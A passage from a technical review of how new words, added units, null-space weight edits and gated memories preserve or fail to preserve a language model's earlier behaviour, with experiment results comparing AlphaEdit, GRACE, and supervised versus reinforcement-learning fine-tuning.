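Some models save memory by using a single table for input and output embeddings. If such a model is allowed to produce the new word, training the word's input embedding also changes its logit, and so changes the model's output probabilities on old prompts. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) added new words to Llama 3.2 3B and trained only the new embeddings. One of these grew so large that the model always generated that word, and its definitions of the new words scored zero. The instruction-trained version of the same model, which also shares its table, did not have this problem. Adding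 ordinary next-token prediction to the training fixed it, probably because this penalises the model for predicting words where they don't belong.

For models with separate tables, Dobler and colleagues suggest either leaving the new word out of the output table or, where existing software requires an entry, filling it with zeros. The zeros are safe only in models like GPT-2 Large. In a model with strongly negative logits, they would cause the failure Hewitt found.

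### When the new word already occurs in old text

The argument so far assumes that old prompts don't contain the new word. Hewitt and colleagues ensure this by using a new symbol that no natural text includes. But in the GPT-2 example, the new word is "Frodo", an ordinary string that the old model could already read in pieces. After the addition, the tokeniser replaces those pieces with the new token, so the model receives a different input for the same text.

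Adding a token can change how the model reads the old words next to it. Hewitt's note gives the example "Aragorn told Frodo to mind Lothlorien". The original tokeniser splits it into 12 tokens, including three for "Aragorn" and four for "Lothlorien". The expanded tokeniser produces six, and only "mind" has the same token as before. Besides the three names, "told" and "to" change too, because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, and these two words lose their space after the new names. Barring the new token from the output doesn't prevent these changes, because they happen before the first layer.

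Dobler and colleagues gave eight models new tokens for words that occur often in medical exam questions, which shortens the text and so saves computing time. The models averaged 66.5% on the questions with the original tokeniser and 57.5% with the new tokens and random embeddings, although none of the old weights had changed. Setting each new embedding to the average of the embeddings of the word's old pieces raised the score to 60.8%.

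Dobler and colleagues' own method tries to restore the old behaviour directly. The base model first processes a passage with the word split into several tokens, and the new embedding is then trained until it produces matching activations at later positions. The best version reached 64.7%, 1.8 points below the original. Dobler and colleagues also had the models define the new words and used a larger model to compare these definitions with the base model's. The larger model rated 76.7% of them as similar, up from 16.6% when the new embedding was an average of the pieces' embeddings. About a quarter of the definitions still differed, even though the base model could already handle these words. The base model's early layers had combined the tokens of each medical word into a meaning, and a single embedding has to replace the result of that processing in every context.

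The same experiments give some evidence for freezing the old embeddings. When Dobler and colleagues trained all the embeddings by next-token prediction on short passages containing the new words, the average was 59.8%, lower than with no training. Training only the new embeddings on the same passages gave 63.0%. They traced the difference to damage to the old embeddings, though they expect less damage in ordinary training, where new words make up a smaller part of the text.

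The full guarantee therefore requires either a new word that old text can't contain or a tokeniser that never produces the new token from typed text. Either way, the model receives every old input unchanged.

### How much can one embedding teach?

A method that protects everything would be of little interest if it taught nothing. In the October experiments, the researchers took the small model Gemma 3 4B and trained one new word for each of seven ways of answering. The training data for each word came from 700 questions, with three responses to each. On 100 other questions they measured how far the word moved the model from its default behaviour towards the behaviour in the training data:

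$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{default score}}{\text{training data score}-\text{default score}}$$

For example, the model's default answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. With the new word, answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap. The table gives the results for all seven words and for two ways of replacing each word with English.

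| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

One new embedding can evidently change a frozen model's behaviour a great deal. Six of the seven words bring its responses close to the training data, but the word for long answers falls well short. With a simpler training objective that only makes the good responses more probable, the average share of the gap closed fell to 70%, and the word for long answers closed just 4%.

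The words were less reliable in sentences unlike the ones used in training. In a follow-up with five of the concepts, words trained only in the phrase "Give me a ~word answer" closed 101% of the gap in that phrase, 75% in other phrasings and 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training on more phrasings raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. So one embedding can keep a usable meaning in new sentences, but it may not combine with other words the way an ordinary adjective does.

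Putting worked examples in the prompt also changes no weights, so it is a natural alternative to training a new word. On the same five concepts, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, less than half as much as the new words did. The examples closed 96% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a trained word may have less of an advantage in models that learn well from examples.

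### Replacing the word with English

In logic, a defined word can always be replaced with its definition. The two right-hand columns of the table show how well an English description can replace a learned word. To get this description, the researchers asked the model that had learned the word twelve questions about it, such as what ~word responses are like. They wrote the opening words of each reply so that the model would answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the replies into one instruction. In plug-in evaluation, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with this instruction and measured whether it had the same effect.

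On average the description came fairly close, at 83% against 92%. These averages slightly overstate how well the description did, because they count overshooting as success. The description of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, meaning it produced answers even worse than those in the training data. If we cap every score at 100%, the averages become 78% and 90%.

Plug-in evaluation shows that a description causes the right behaviour, but not that the model accurately described what the word means to it. The replies often showed the behaviour too. For example, a model asked about the "like" word filled its replies with "like", and the researchers suspect that this influenced Gemini's summary. Even so, that summary closed only 32% of the gap.

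The model listed single-word synonyms for the new words, and the researchers tried each synonym in "Give me a … answer". Some of these lists seem to reflect where the embedding started rather than what it learned. The "like" word started as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise", but "precise" closed 48% of the gap, and Gemma does give shorter answers when someone asks for a precise one.

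One synonym, "lack", came from an informal experiment with the single-sentence word. Gemma was asked for ten synonyms, and its response included "lack" along with a false statement that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new embedding, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because people see no connection between the word and its effect.

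The base model must already have responded to "lack" in this way, since none of its weights had changed. This suggests that a new embedding often works by eliciting behaviour the model already has. Hewitt and colleagues' first paper has a similar example. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. A new word trained to ask for a different response made the guesses much more varied. Gemma could evidently produce the other numbers, but the ordinary prompt rarely elicited them.

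A new word can change a frozen model's behaviour without making its answers more reliable. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) took 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models sometimes make. They replaced the word "hallucinations" with a new token throughout and trained the token's embedding to help predict the rest of the text. On 1,000 factual questions, the frozen Llama 3.1 8B gave made-up answers 28.7% of the time. Telling it not to generate the new token lowered this to 21.9%, and telling it to do so raised it to 31.2%, so the embedding had captured something of the concept. But the first instruction also lowered correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. The share of attempted questions it got right fell from 46.7% to 44.6%, so the token didn't make the model better at declining the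 questions it would have got wrong. The plain English instruction not to generate hallucinations had much the same effect.

### Compared with changing the weights

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared neologism learning with LoRA. They taught Mistral 7B to give answers of under 50 words and, separately, answers suitable for schoolchildren. Each new word has 4,096 trained parameters, while each LoRA version has about 3.4 million.

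The base model's answers averaged 303 words. With the new word they averaged 53, which closed 95.5% of the gap to the training data. The LoRA model averaged 346 words because it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its median answer was 75.5 words, which closed 86.9% of the gap. For child-friendly answers, the new word closed 69.2% of the gap and LoRA 60.3%. Another model rated all the answers for accuracy and relevance. The median rating was 9 out of 10 for every method, and the base model had a slightly higher average than the others.

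These results don't show that neologism learning is the stronger method. Park and colleagues used the same settings for both methods without tuning them for LoRA, and they acknowledge that this limits the comparison. They also trained the child-friendly word for ten passes over the data, but LoRA for only five. Plain English instructions did about as well as the new word on short answers and better on child-friendly ones, at 85.7%. Such instructions also leave the weights unchanged.

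The two methods differ more clearly in how well they preserve earlier behaviour, although part of the difference comes from the design of the experiment. Park and colleagues trained the LoRA model on questions with no special word in them, so it learned to give short answers to everyone. With the new-word model, users can still get ordinary answers by leaving the word out. A LoRA model could also learn to shorten its answers only when a prompt contains a certain word, and it might then treat other prompts much as before. But it would still use its changed weights on those other prompts, so someone would have to test whether its answers to them had changed.

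## Can new units or restricted weight changes protect the old function?

Training a single new embedding gives a model only a few thousand new trainable numbers. Engineers who want to teach it more without altering every weight can add hidden units or change the existing weights only in directions that old inputs don't use. There is a short proof that each method preserves the old function, but the proof for new units holds only until the first training step, and the proof for restricted changes covers only the inputs that someone has listed.

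### Copying hidden units

Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W_1$, which gives a long list of hidden units, applies a non-linear function $f$ to each of them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$ to return to the original width. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, double the number of hidden units by placing a second copy of $W_1$ beside the first. They then halve $W_2$ and stack two copies of the result. If $Y$ stands for $f(XW_1)$, the hidden units now hold $Y$ twice, and the output is

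$$\begin{bmatrix} Y & Y \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 W_2 \\ \tfrac12 W_2 \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac12 YW_2 + \tfrac12 YW_2 = YW_2$$

This is what the original MLP computed. The change is function-preserving, meaning that immediately after it, the output is identical for every possible input. The same algebra works for any number of copies k if each copy of $W_2$ is multiplied by 1/k.

The idea goes back to Net2Net (2015), which widened networks by copying units and dividing their outgoing weights, mainly so that engineers could train a larger network without starting again. Progressive neural networks (2016) instead give each new task its own column of units, which can take input from the older columns but never sends output to them. The old columns stay frozen, so the old tasks keep exactly the same outputs, provided that someone specifies which column to use.

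Adila and colleagues' copied units contribute to the old output, so the expanded model matches the original only until training begins. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by 2 and has an outgoing weight of 4. An input of 3 gives a hidden value of 6 and an output of 24. After copying, there are two such units with outgoing weights of 2, and each contributes 12. If the first training step raises the new unit's incoming weight from 2 to 2.1, its contribution rises to 12.6 and the output to 24.6. The output for the old input changes even though the original unit is frozen, because half of that output now comes from weights that training can change.

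We therefore need experiments to find out how much the old behaviour changes. Adila and colleagues taught Gemma 3 1B four tasks: English–French translation, entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another), science questions and mathematics problems. In their main variant, G-Freeze, they trained only the new weights, which added about 60% to the original number of weights. They measured retention only on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to.

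G-Freeze learned the new tasks about as well as standard fine-tuning did, except for mathematics. Its WinoGrande accuracy stayed within 2% either way as the researchers varied the number of expanded layers, while standard fine-tuning on translation and entailment lowered it almost to zero. That contrast probably overstates the difference in retained knowledge. WinoGrande questions have two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped answering in the expected form, as did the code-trained models that Harmon and colleagues studied.

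Adila and colleagues also compared the models' function vectors. Researchers compute a function vector by giving the model prompts with worked examples of a task, finding the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for getting the task right, and adding up those heads' average activations. For entailment, the cosine similarity between the original model's function vector and the grown model's was 0.95, compared with 0.28 after standard fine-tuning. For translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58. Even the grown models had changed considerably inside, since only five of the ten most important heads were the same as before.

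For mathematics, a second variant called G-Train did better. It trains both copies of $W_1$ and freezes both halves of $W_2$, on the theory that $W_2$ holds most of the factual knowledge. WinoGrande accuracy declined gradually as the researchers expanded more layers. As described, though, G-Train may not add any capacity. The two copies of $W_1$ start out equal and feed into equal frozen halves of $W_2$, so gradient descent updates them equally and they stay equal. If training turns each copy into $A$, the output is $\tfrac12 f(XA)W_2 + \tfrac12 f(XA)W_2 = f(XA)W_2$, which a network of the original size could also compute. Unless the software adds noise that separates the copies, G-Train amounts to fine-tuning $W_1$ in the original model.

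Adila and colleagues conclude that their method completely eliminates catastrophic forgetting. They report the same pattern for Gemma 3 4B, but one benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Adila and colleagues also found that freezing the old weights does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities. They added new layers whose weights started at zero, so the layers initially contributed nothing, and trained only those layers. WinoGrande accuracy fell sharply as they added more layers, although the original weights had not changed. They attribute the better results of their own method to its new units starting as copies of useful old ones, but they have no proof that training will preserve the old behaviour.

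### Changing weights where old inputs don't reach

Researchers who edit facts in language models usually change $W_2$ itself. They treat it as a lookup table. For example, the hidden units' activations for "Eiffel Tower" are a key, k, and the output $W_2k$ is a value that later layers use to produce "Paris". Adding a matrix D to $W_2$ changes the value for k by Dk, so an old key keeps its value if and only if Dk = 0. In null-space editing, researchers look for a D that meets this condition for every protected key.

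The two-weight network from the beginning started with weights (1, 0). Keeping its output for the old input (1, 0) unchanged requires the first entry of D to be zero. The change D = (0, 2) meets this requirement and raises the output for the new input (1, 1) from 1 to 3. But it also raises the output for (0.8, 0.6), which we didn't list as protected, from 0.8 to 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.

Suppose we protect (0.8, 0.6) instead. D must then be a multiple of (0.6, −0.8), and the only multiple that raises the output for (1, 1) by 2 is (−6, 8). This change is five times as large as (0, 2) because the new input points in nearly the same direction as the protected one, so only a small part of it is perpendicular to the protected input. The output for an unlisted input of (0, 1) would now change by 8. If we limit the size of D to avoid such side effects, the output for (1, 1) no longer rises by the full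 2. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where projecting an update away from protected directions weakens the edit when the new fact's key overlaps with them.

If we protect both (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the only permitted change is (0, 0), because these two independent directions span the plane. Similarly, a layer with n hidden units can't learn anything new once we protect n independent keys.

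Real keys do overlap. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how far an ordinary edit, with no null-space condition, spills over onto other facts. If an edit changes the value for key $k_e$ by some amount, the value for another key $k_j$ changes by that amount multiplied by

$$p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}$$

where C is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the stored keys, and corrects for directions that many of them share. If p is 0.1, the other fact's value moves by a tenth of the edit. Repeated edits add up. A thousand edits with p = 0.01 would together move an old value by ten times the size of a single edit if they all pushed the same way, and by about 0.3 times if they pushed in unrelated directions. Only if p is zero for every pair is editing harmless.

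Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models and found spillover in every layer. Most values were close to zero, and they were closer in larger models, but some pairs of facts were almost inseparable. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer also makes the model give French for Bukovsky. If two subjects have the same key, they get the same value whatever the matrix is, so no null-space method can edit one while protecting the other.

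### AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turned the null-space condition into a practical editing method in *AlphaEdit*. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so they followed earlier work in estimating the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. In Llama 3 8B, each MLP has 14,336 hidden units, so 100,000 keys would be expected to span the whole space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) report in *BetaEdit* that the keys usually do. When they do, any change to the weights affects at least one protected key.

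Fang and colleagues get round this with a cut-off. For each direction, they compute an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the protected keys extend along it, and they treat the direction as empty if the eigenvalue is below 0.01. This leaves some directions free for editing, but the values of the protected keys stay only approximately the same.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's cut-off protected only a few dozen directions in a Llama 3 8B layer, leaving the rest free to change. Switching off the projection alone hardly changed the results in most of the settings they tried. A penalty on the size of each weight change, also part of AlphaEdit, mattered much more. AlphaEdit had introduced the penalty and the projection together, so comparing it with older methods could not show which of them helped. When Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off to protect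 more directions, related facts survived better, but the model learned far fewer of the new facts.

In Fang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit did much better than earlier methods. They taught Llama 3 8B 2,000 false facts from the CounterFact benchmark, in batches of 100. Afterwards the model preferred the new answer to the old one 98.9% of the time. Its scores on six general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits. But its score on related facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof didn't rule out this drop because it doesn't cover keys outside the protected list.

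*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) independently reproduced these results and then made further edits. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on edited facts, and how often it gave the original answer the higher probability on related facts. Choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50% on either measure.

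| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited facts** | | | | |
| 2,000 edits | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 edits | 49.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 edits | 69.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 97.8% |
| **Related facts** | | | | |
| Before editing | 89.5% | 87.1% | 78.1% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 edits | 69.0% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 edits | 49.5% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
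| 10,000 edits | 52.9% | 44.9% | 51.8% | 62.2% |

GPT-J's recovery is odd because the second 5,000 edits don't repeat the first 5,000, so they shouldn't restore those earlier edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. When Liu and colleagues edited GPT-J one fact at a time, 95.9% of the new facts were in place after 5,000 edits, even by a stricter measure that required the new answer to be the most probable of all. Something may therefore have gone wrong in the 5,000-edit run on GPT-J.

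The failure on Llama is better supported. Liu and colleagues made CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time and found that after 5,000 edits, none of them worked. *HoReN* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit's score for leaving unrelated answers alone fell from 0.65 to 0.03 on Llama 3.1 8B between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. The number of edits before failure depends on the facts as well as the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ZsRE, a different set of questions, Llama still gave 84.2% of the new answers after 5,000 edits, but none after 10,000.

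General abilities also declined. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the course of 10,000 edits, and its score on a set of yes/no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, its handling of requests it should refuse also deteriorated sharply.

Even at 2,000 edits, when most scores matched the original paper, the edited models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generated the text, but replacing that code seemed to help only the unedited models. They couldn't determine whether the editing or the remaining software caused the incoherence. If the editing did, scores based on comparing the probabilities of two answers didn't reflect severe damage.

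Two newer models failed without a long run of edits. After 2,000 edits, Phi-3 preferred the new answer 48.9% of the time and Gemma 2 45.3%. Gemma 2's score on related facts fell from 86.1% to 55.2%, so the procedure did a lot of damage and taught it little. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit assumes a different layer design from the one these models use.

### Why the protection wears out

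Liu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the cut-off. Each edit moves the protected values slightly, and the movements add up. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the total movement under AlphaEdit grew steadily and was often greater than under MEMIT, an older method that doesn't use a null space.

The list of protected keys also goes out of date, because each newly added fact needs protection from later edits. AlphaEdit penalises changes to earlier edits, but its projection stays fixed. *EvoEdit* (2025) instead re-estimates the null space as the set of protected keys grows. Liu and colleagues recompute the null space every 1,000 edits and also penalise any movement of the protected values. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with their method, Llama 3 8B retained 73.2% of the new facts and scored 57.4% on MMLU. When they left out either the recomputation or the penalty, all the edits failed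 and the MMLU score was 10%.

Even this method didn't preserve the old function. Liu and colleagues preserved the model's general abilities, but after 10,000 edits its first choice was correct for only 10.2% of questions about related facts, down from 21.8% before the edits.

The choice of text for the protected keys can matter as much as the number of edits. According to *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with keys from Wikipedia text reduced Qwen3's scores on school mathematics and programming almost to zero. With another set of protected keys, the same method kept both scores close to their original values. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 stayed stable with either set, so testing only those two models would not have revealed the problem.

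Most of these experiments change one fact about one subject at a time, so each edit has a fairly distinct key. A concept that applies to many subjects may be harder to add. Liu and colleagues tried placing each edit at the last word of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", rather than at the subject's name. After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, 54.7% worked with this placement, compared with 96.8% at the subject's name. After 2,000 edits, none worked, compared with 95.6% at the subject's name. The keys for "is" are similar across many sentences, so the edits interfere with each other.

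### Adding a switch

To protect inputs that nobody has listed, engineers can leave the base model frozen and add a module that takes part only when the new concept is relevant. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

$$\text{base}(x) + g(x)\times\text{new}(x)$$

where g(x) is a switch. When g(x) is zero, the new module has no effect on the output, whatever it has learned. In neologism learning, the user operates the switch by typing the new word. If the concept has to apply to ordinary text, the system needs a rule for recognising when to turn the module on.

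The switch on a new module has to be exactly zero on old inputs. Many networks use a smooth function that approaches zero without reaching it, and a module whose switch is at 0.001 still contributes a thousandth of its output. A router that weights modules by softmax also gives each of them a positive share. A hard threshold or a rule that uses only the highest-scoring module avoids this, but a small change in an input near the boundary can then change the output abruptly.

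Several editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a separate component. SERAC (2022) keeps edits in an external memory and sends relevant questions to a small second model. GRACE (2023) stores activations in a codebook, with a replacement output for each, and WISE (2024) puts new facts in a side memory. Whether these methods preserve old behaviour depends on when the added component is used.

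A simple switch turns on when an input falls within a set radius of a stored key. Suppose the key is (1, 0), an unrelated old input is (0.8, 0.6), and a rewording of the new fact produces (0.7, 0.7). The old input is 0.63 away from the key and the rewording is 0.76 away. With a radius of 0.5, the old input keeps its output exactly, but the rewording doesn't trigger the new fact. A radius of 0.8 includes the rewording but also changes the old input's output. No radius can include the rewording and exclude the old input, because the old input is closer to the key. The system would need a better measure of similarity.

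GRACE seems to stay off too often. *HoReN* reports that it scored between 0.01 and 0.03, where 1 is perfect, for applying edits to reworded questions. Yang and colleagues found problems both with applying edits and with leaving related facts unchanged. After they used GRACE to teach Llama 3 8B 1,000 CounterFact facts, the model preferred the new answer only 21.8% of the time and scored 78.1% on related facts. Suresh and Hariharan's unedited Llama scored 89.5% on the same kind of question. The samples and set-ups differ, but the two scores would probably be closer if the switch had always stayed off on related questions.

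*HoReN*'s own method also stores an entry for each edit, but matches inputs to entries by direction. After 10,000 ZsRE edits on four models, its score for leaving unrelated answers alone was between 0.97 and 1.00, and its score for applying edits to reworded questions was at least 0.89 on three of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, all its scores were still above 0.89 after 50,000 edits, whereas AlphaEdit had failed on that model at 5,000. Adding an entry doesn't move the boundaries around existing ones, so edits don't degrade each other as they do when they share a weight matrix.

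However, every new entry creates another region where the switch can turn on by mistake. If each entry responded to one old input in a million, and different entries responded to different inputs, 50,000 entries would affect 5% of old inputs. A score of 0.97 also means that about three in 100 unrelated answers may have changed.

A switch makes preservation easier to test. When it stays off throughout a text, the frozen base model does the same calculation as before, so a tester can count how often the switch turns on, without comparing answers or allowing for random variation between runs. If the switch turned on for none of 100,000 independently drawn earlier inputs, the 3/n bound would put its true activation rate on such inputs below about 0.003%.

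## How much does ordinary fine-tuning forget, and what predicts it?

Most fine-tuning has no switch, list of protected inputs or frozen weights. Developers usually choose between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and on-policy reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers that people or another model wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Neither method guarantees that old behaviour survives, but the amount of forgetting differs greatly between them.

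Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained separate copies on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The SFT examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only examples with the right final answer. They measured retention on six benchmarks covering common sense, popular misconceptions, exam questions, following instructions, resolving ambiguous references and programming.

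Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, because a model that trains harder tends to learn more and forget more. They then compared the best scores on old tasks that each method could reach at each level of new-task accuracy. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. The pattern was similar for OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. Size didn't help much. When the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger models started with better old scores but lost them in much the same way.

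Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-weight Llama. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, which include mathematics and two safety tests. Both are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

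| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

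SFT also gained more on IFEval, which could explain part of its larger drop. The fairest comparison is Qwen on MMLU, where the gains are within a point of each other and the drops are 14.6 and 0.2 points.

SFT probably does some of its damage to how a model responds rather than to what it knows. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. The zero suggests that the model had stopped responding normally to chat requests. Adila and colleagues' fine-tuned models similarly scored near zero on a two-option test. Both studies report average scores, so we can't tell from a drop of 0.2 how many individual answers changed.

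### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the base model to the updated one, averaged over inputs from the *new* task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ is the updated one. A developer can measure this during training without any old data, which would be convenient if it were reliable.

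Testing the idea properly takes hundreds of training runs, so the researchers built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit from 0 to 9 that is even if the one in the picture is even, or odd if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network first learned this task and clothing recognition together, from 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

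The toy task has many equally correct solutions, and they can lie at very different distances from the base model. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the base network gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. It is right 80% of the time. Here are two ways of being right 99% of the time:

| | "0" | Each other even label | Each odd label | KL divergence from base (nats) |
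|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Evens stay equal | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Nearly always "0" | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 3.11 |

SFT can produce something like the last row. In one version, the training label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity, so the reward did not favour 0 over other even digits.

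Forgetting followed the same curve for both methods when plotted against this divergence, with an R² of 0.96. Two SFT runs with different arbitrary labels forgot different amounts, but each forgot about as much as its divergence predicted. The R² was lower in the language models, at 0.71.

Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the toy task. The size of the weight changes had an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on how it was calculated, and the change in activations had an R² of about 0.5. This is some evidence against the explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) that SFT forgets more because it changes the weights more. Another proposal was that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced that pattern to a low-precision number format, which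 rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same. The direction of the KL divergence matters less than they suggest, however, since the opposite direction had an R² of 0.93.

The most persuasive test used SFT to train the network toward a solution close to the base network's. In the toy task, one can calculate the correct distribution closest to the base network's for each picture. (In the example, it gives each even label 0.2.) SFT on labels drawn from this distribution retained more about clothing than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as that network. So, at least in the toy task, forgetting depended on which solution the network learned, and reinforcement learning gave no protection of its own.

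### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a base model gives two correct answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. If we sample its answers and throw away the wrong ones, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the first is still three times as likely as the second.

No distribution that is always correct lies closer to the base model than this one. Write p for the base distribution, S for the set of correct answers, and q for any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

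$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)\bigr) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every q. In the example it is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, which is the smallest divergence possible for a q that is never wrong. The other term is zero only if q keeps the old proportions among the correct answers. A teacher who always gives the second answer is also never wrong, but the divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

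Reinforcement learning moves the model slightly towards the filtered distribution at each step. It rarely samples answers that the model is very unlikely to give, so it has little chance to reinforce them. SFT raises the probability of whatever is in the dataset, however unlikely the base model was to produce it.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution nearest to where it began. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, and real training steps don't exactly preserve the proportions between the probabilities of correct answers. In the simplest case, a step raises the logit of each correct answer by an amount proportional to its current probability. The logit of an answer with probability 0.6 would therefore rise three times as much as that of an answer with probability 0.2, and the ratio between their probabilities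 would slowly grow. The proof makes it plausible that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the base model, but it doesn't show that training reaches the nearest correct solution in practice.

This argument doesn't explain why learning a teacher's phrasing should make a model *wrong* about old questions. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe one way this can happen in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. In their setup, every answer belongs to one of two classes, such as yes and no, and each class has several phrasings. The model gives the phrasing with the highest score. Suppose that on an old question both phrasings of no score 1.2 and both phrasings of yes score 1.0, so the model correctly says no. It then learns a new task from a teacher who always says "certainly" for yes but varies the wording for no. On the old question, this training also raises the score of "certainly"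 by 0.5 and lowers the other phrasing of yes by 0.5. The average score for yes is still 1.0, but "certainly" now scores 1.5, which is higher than either phrasing of no, so the model gives the wrong answer.

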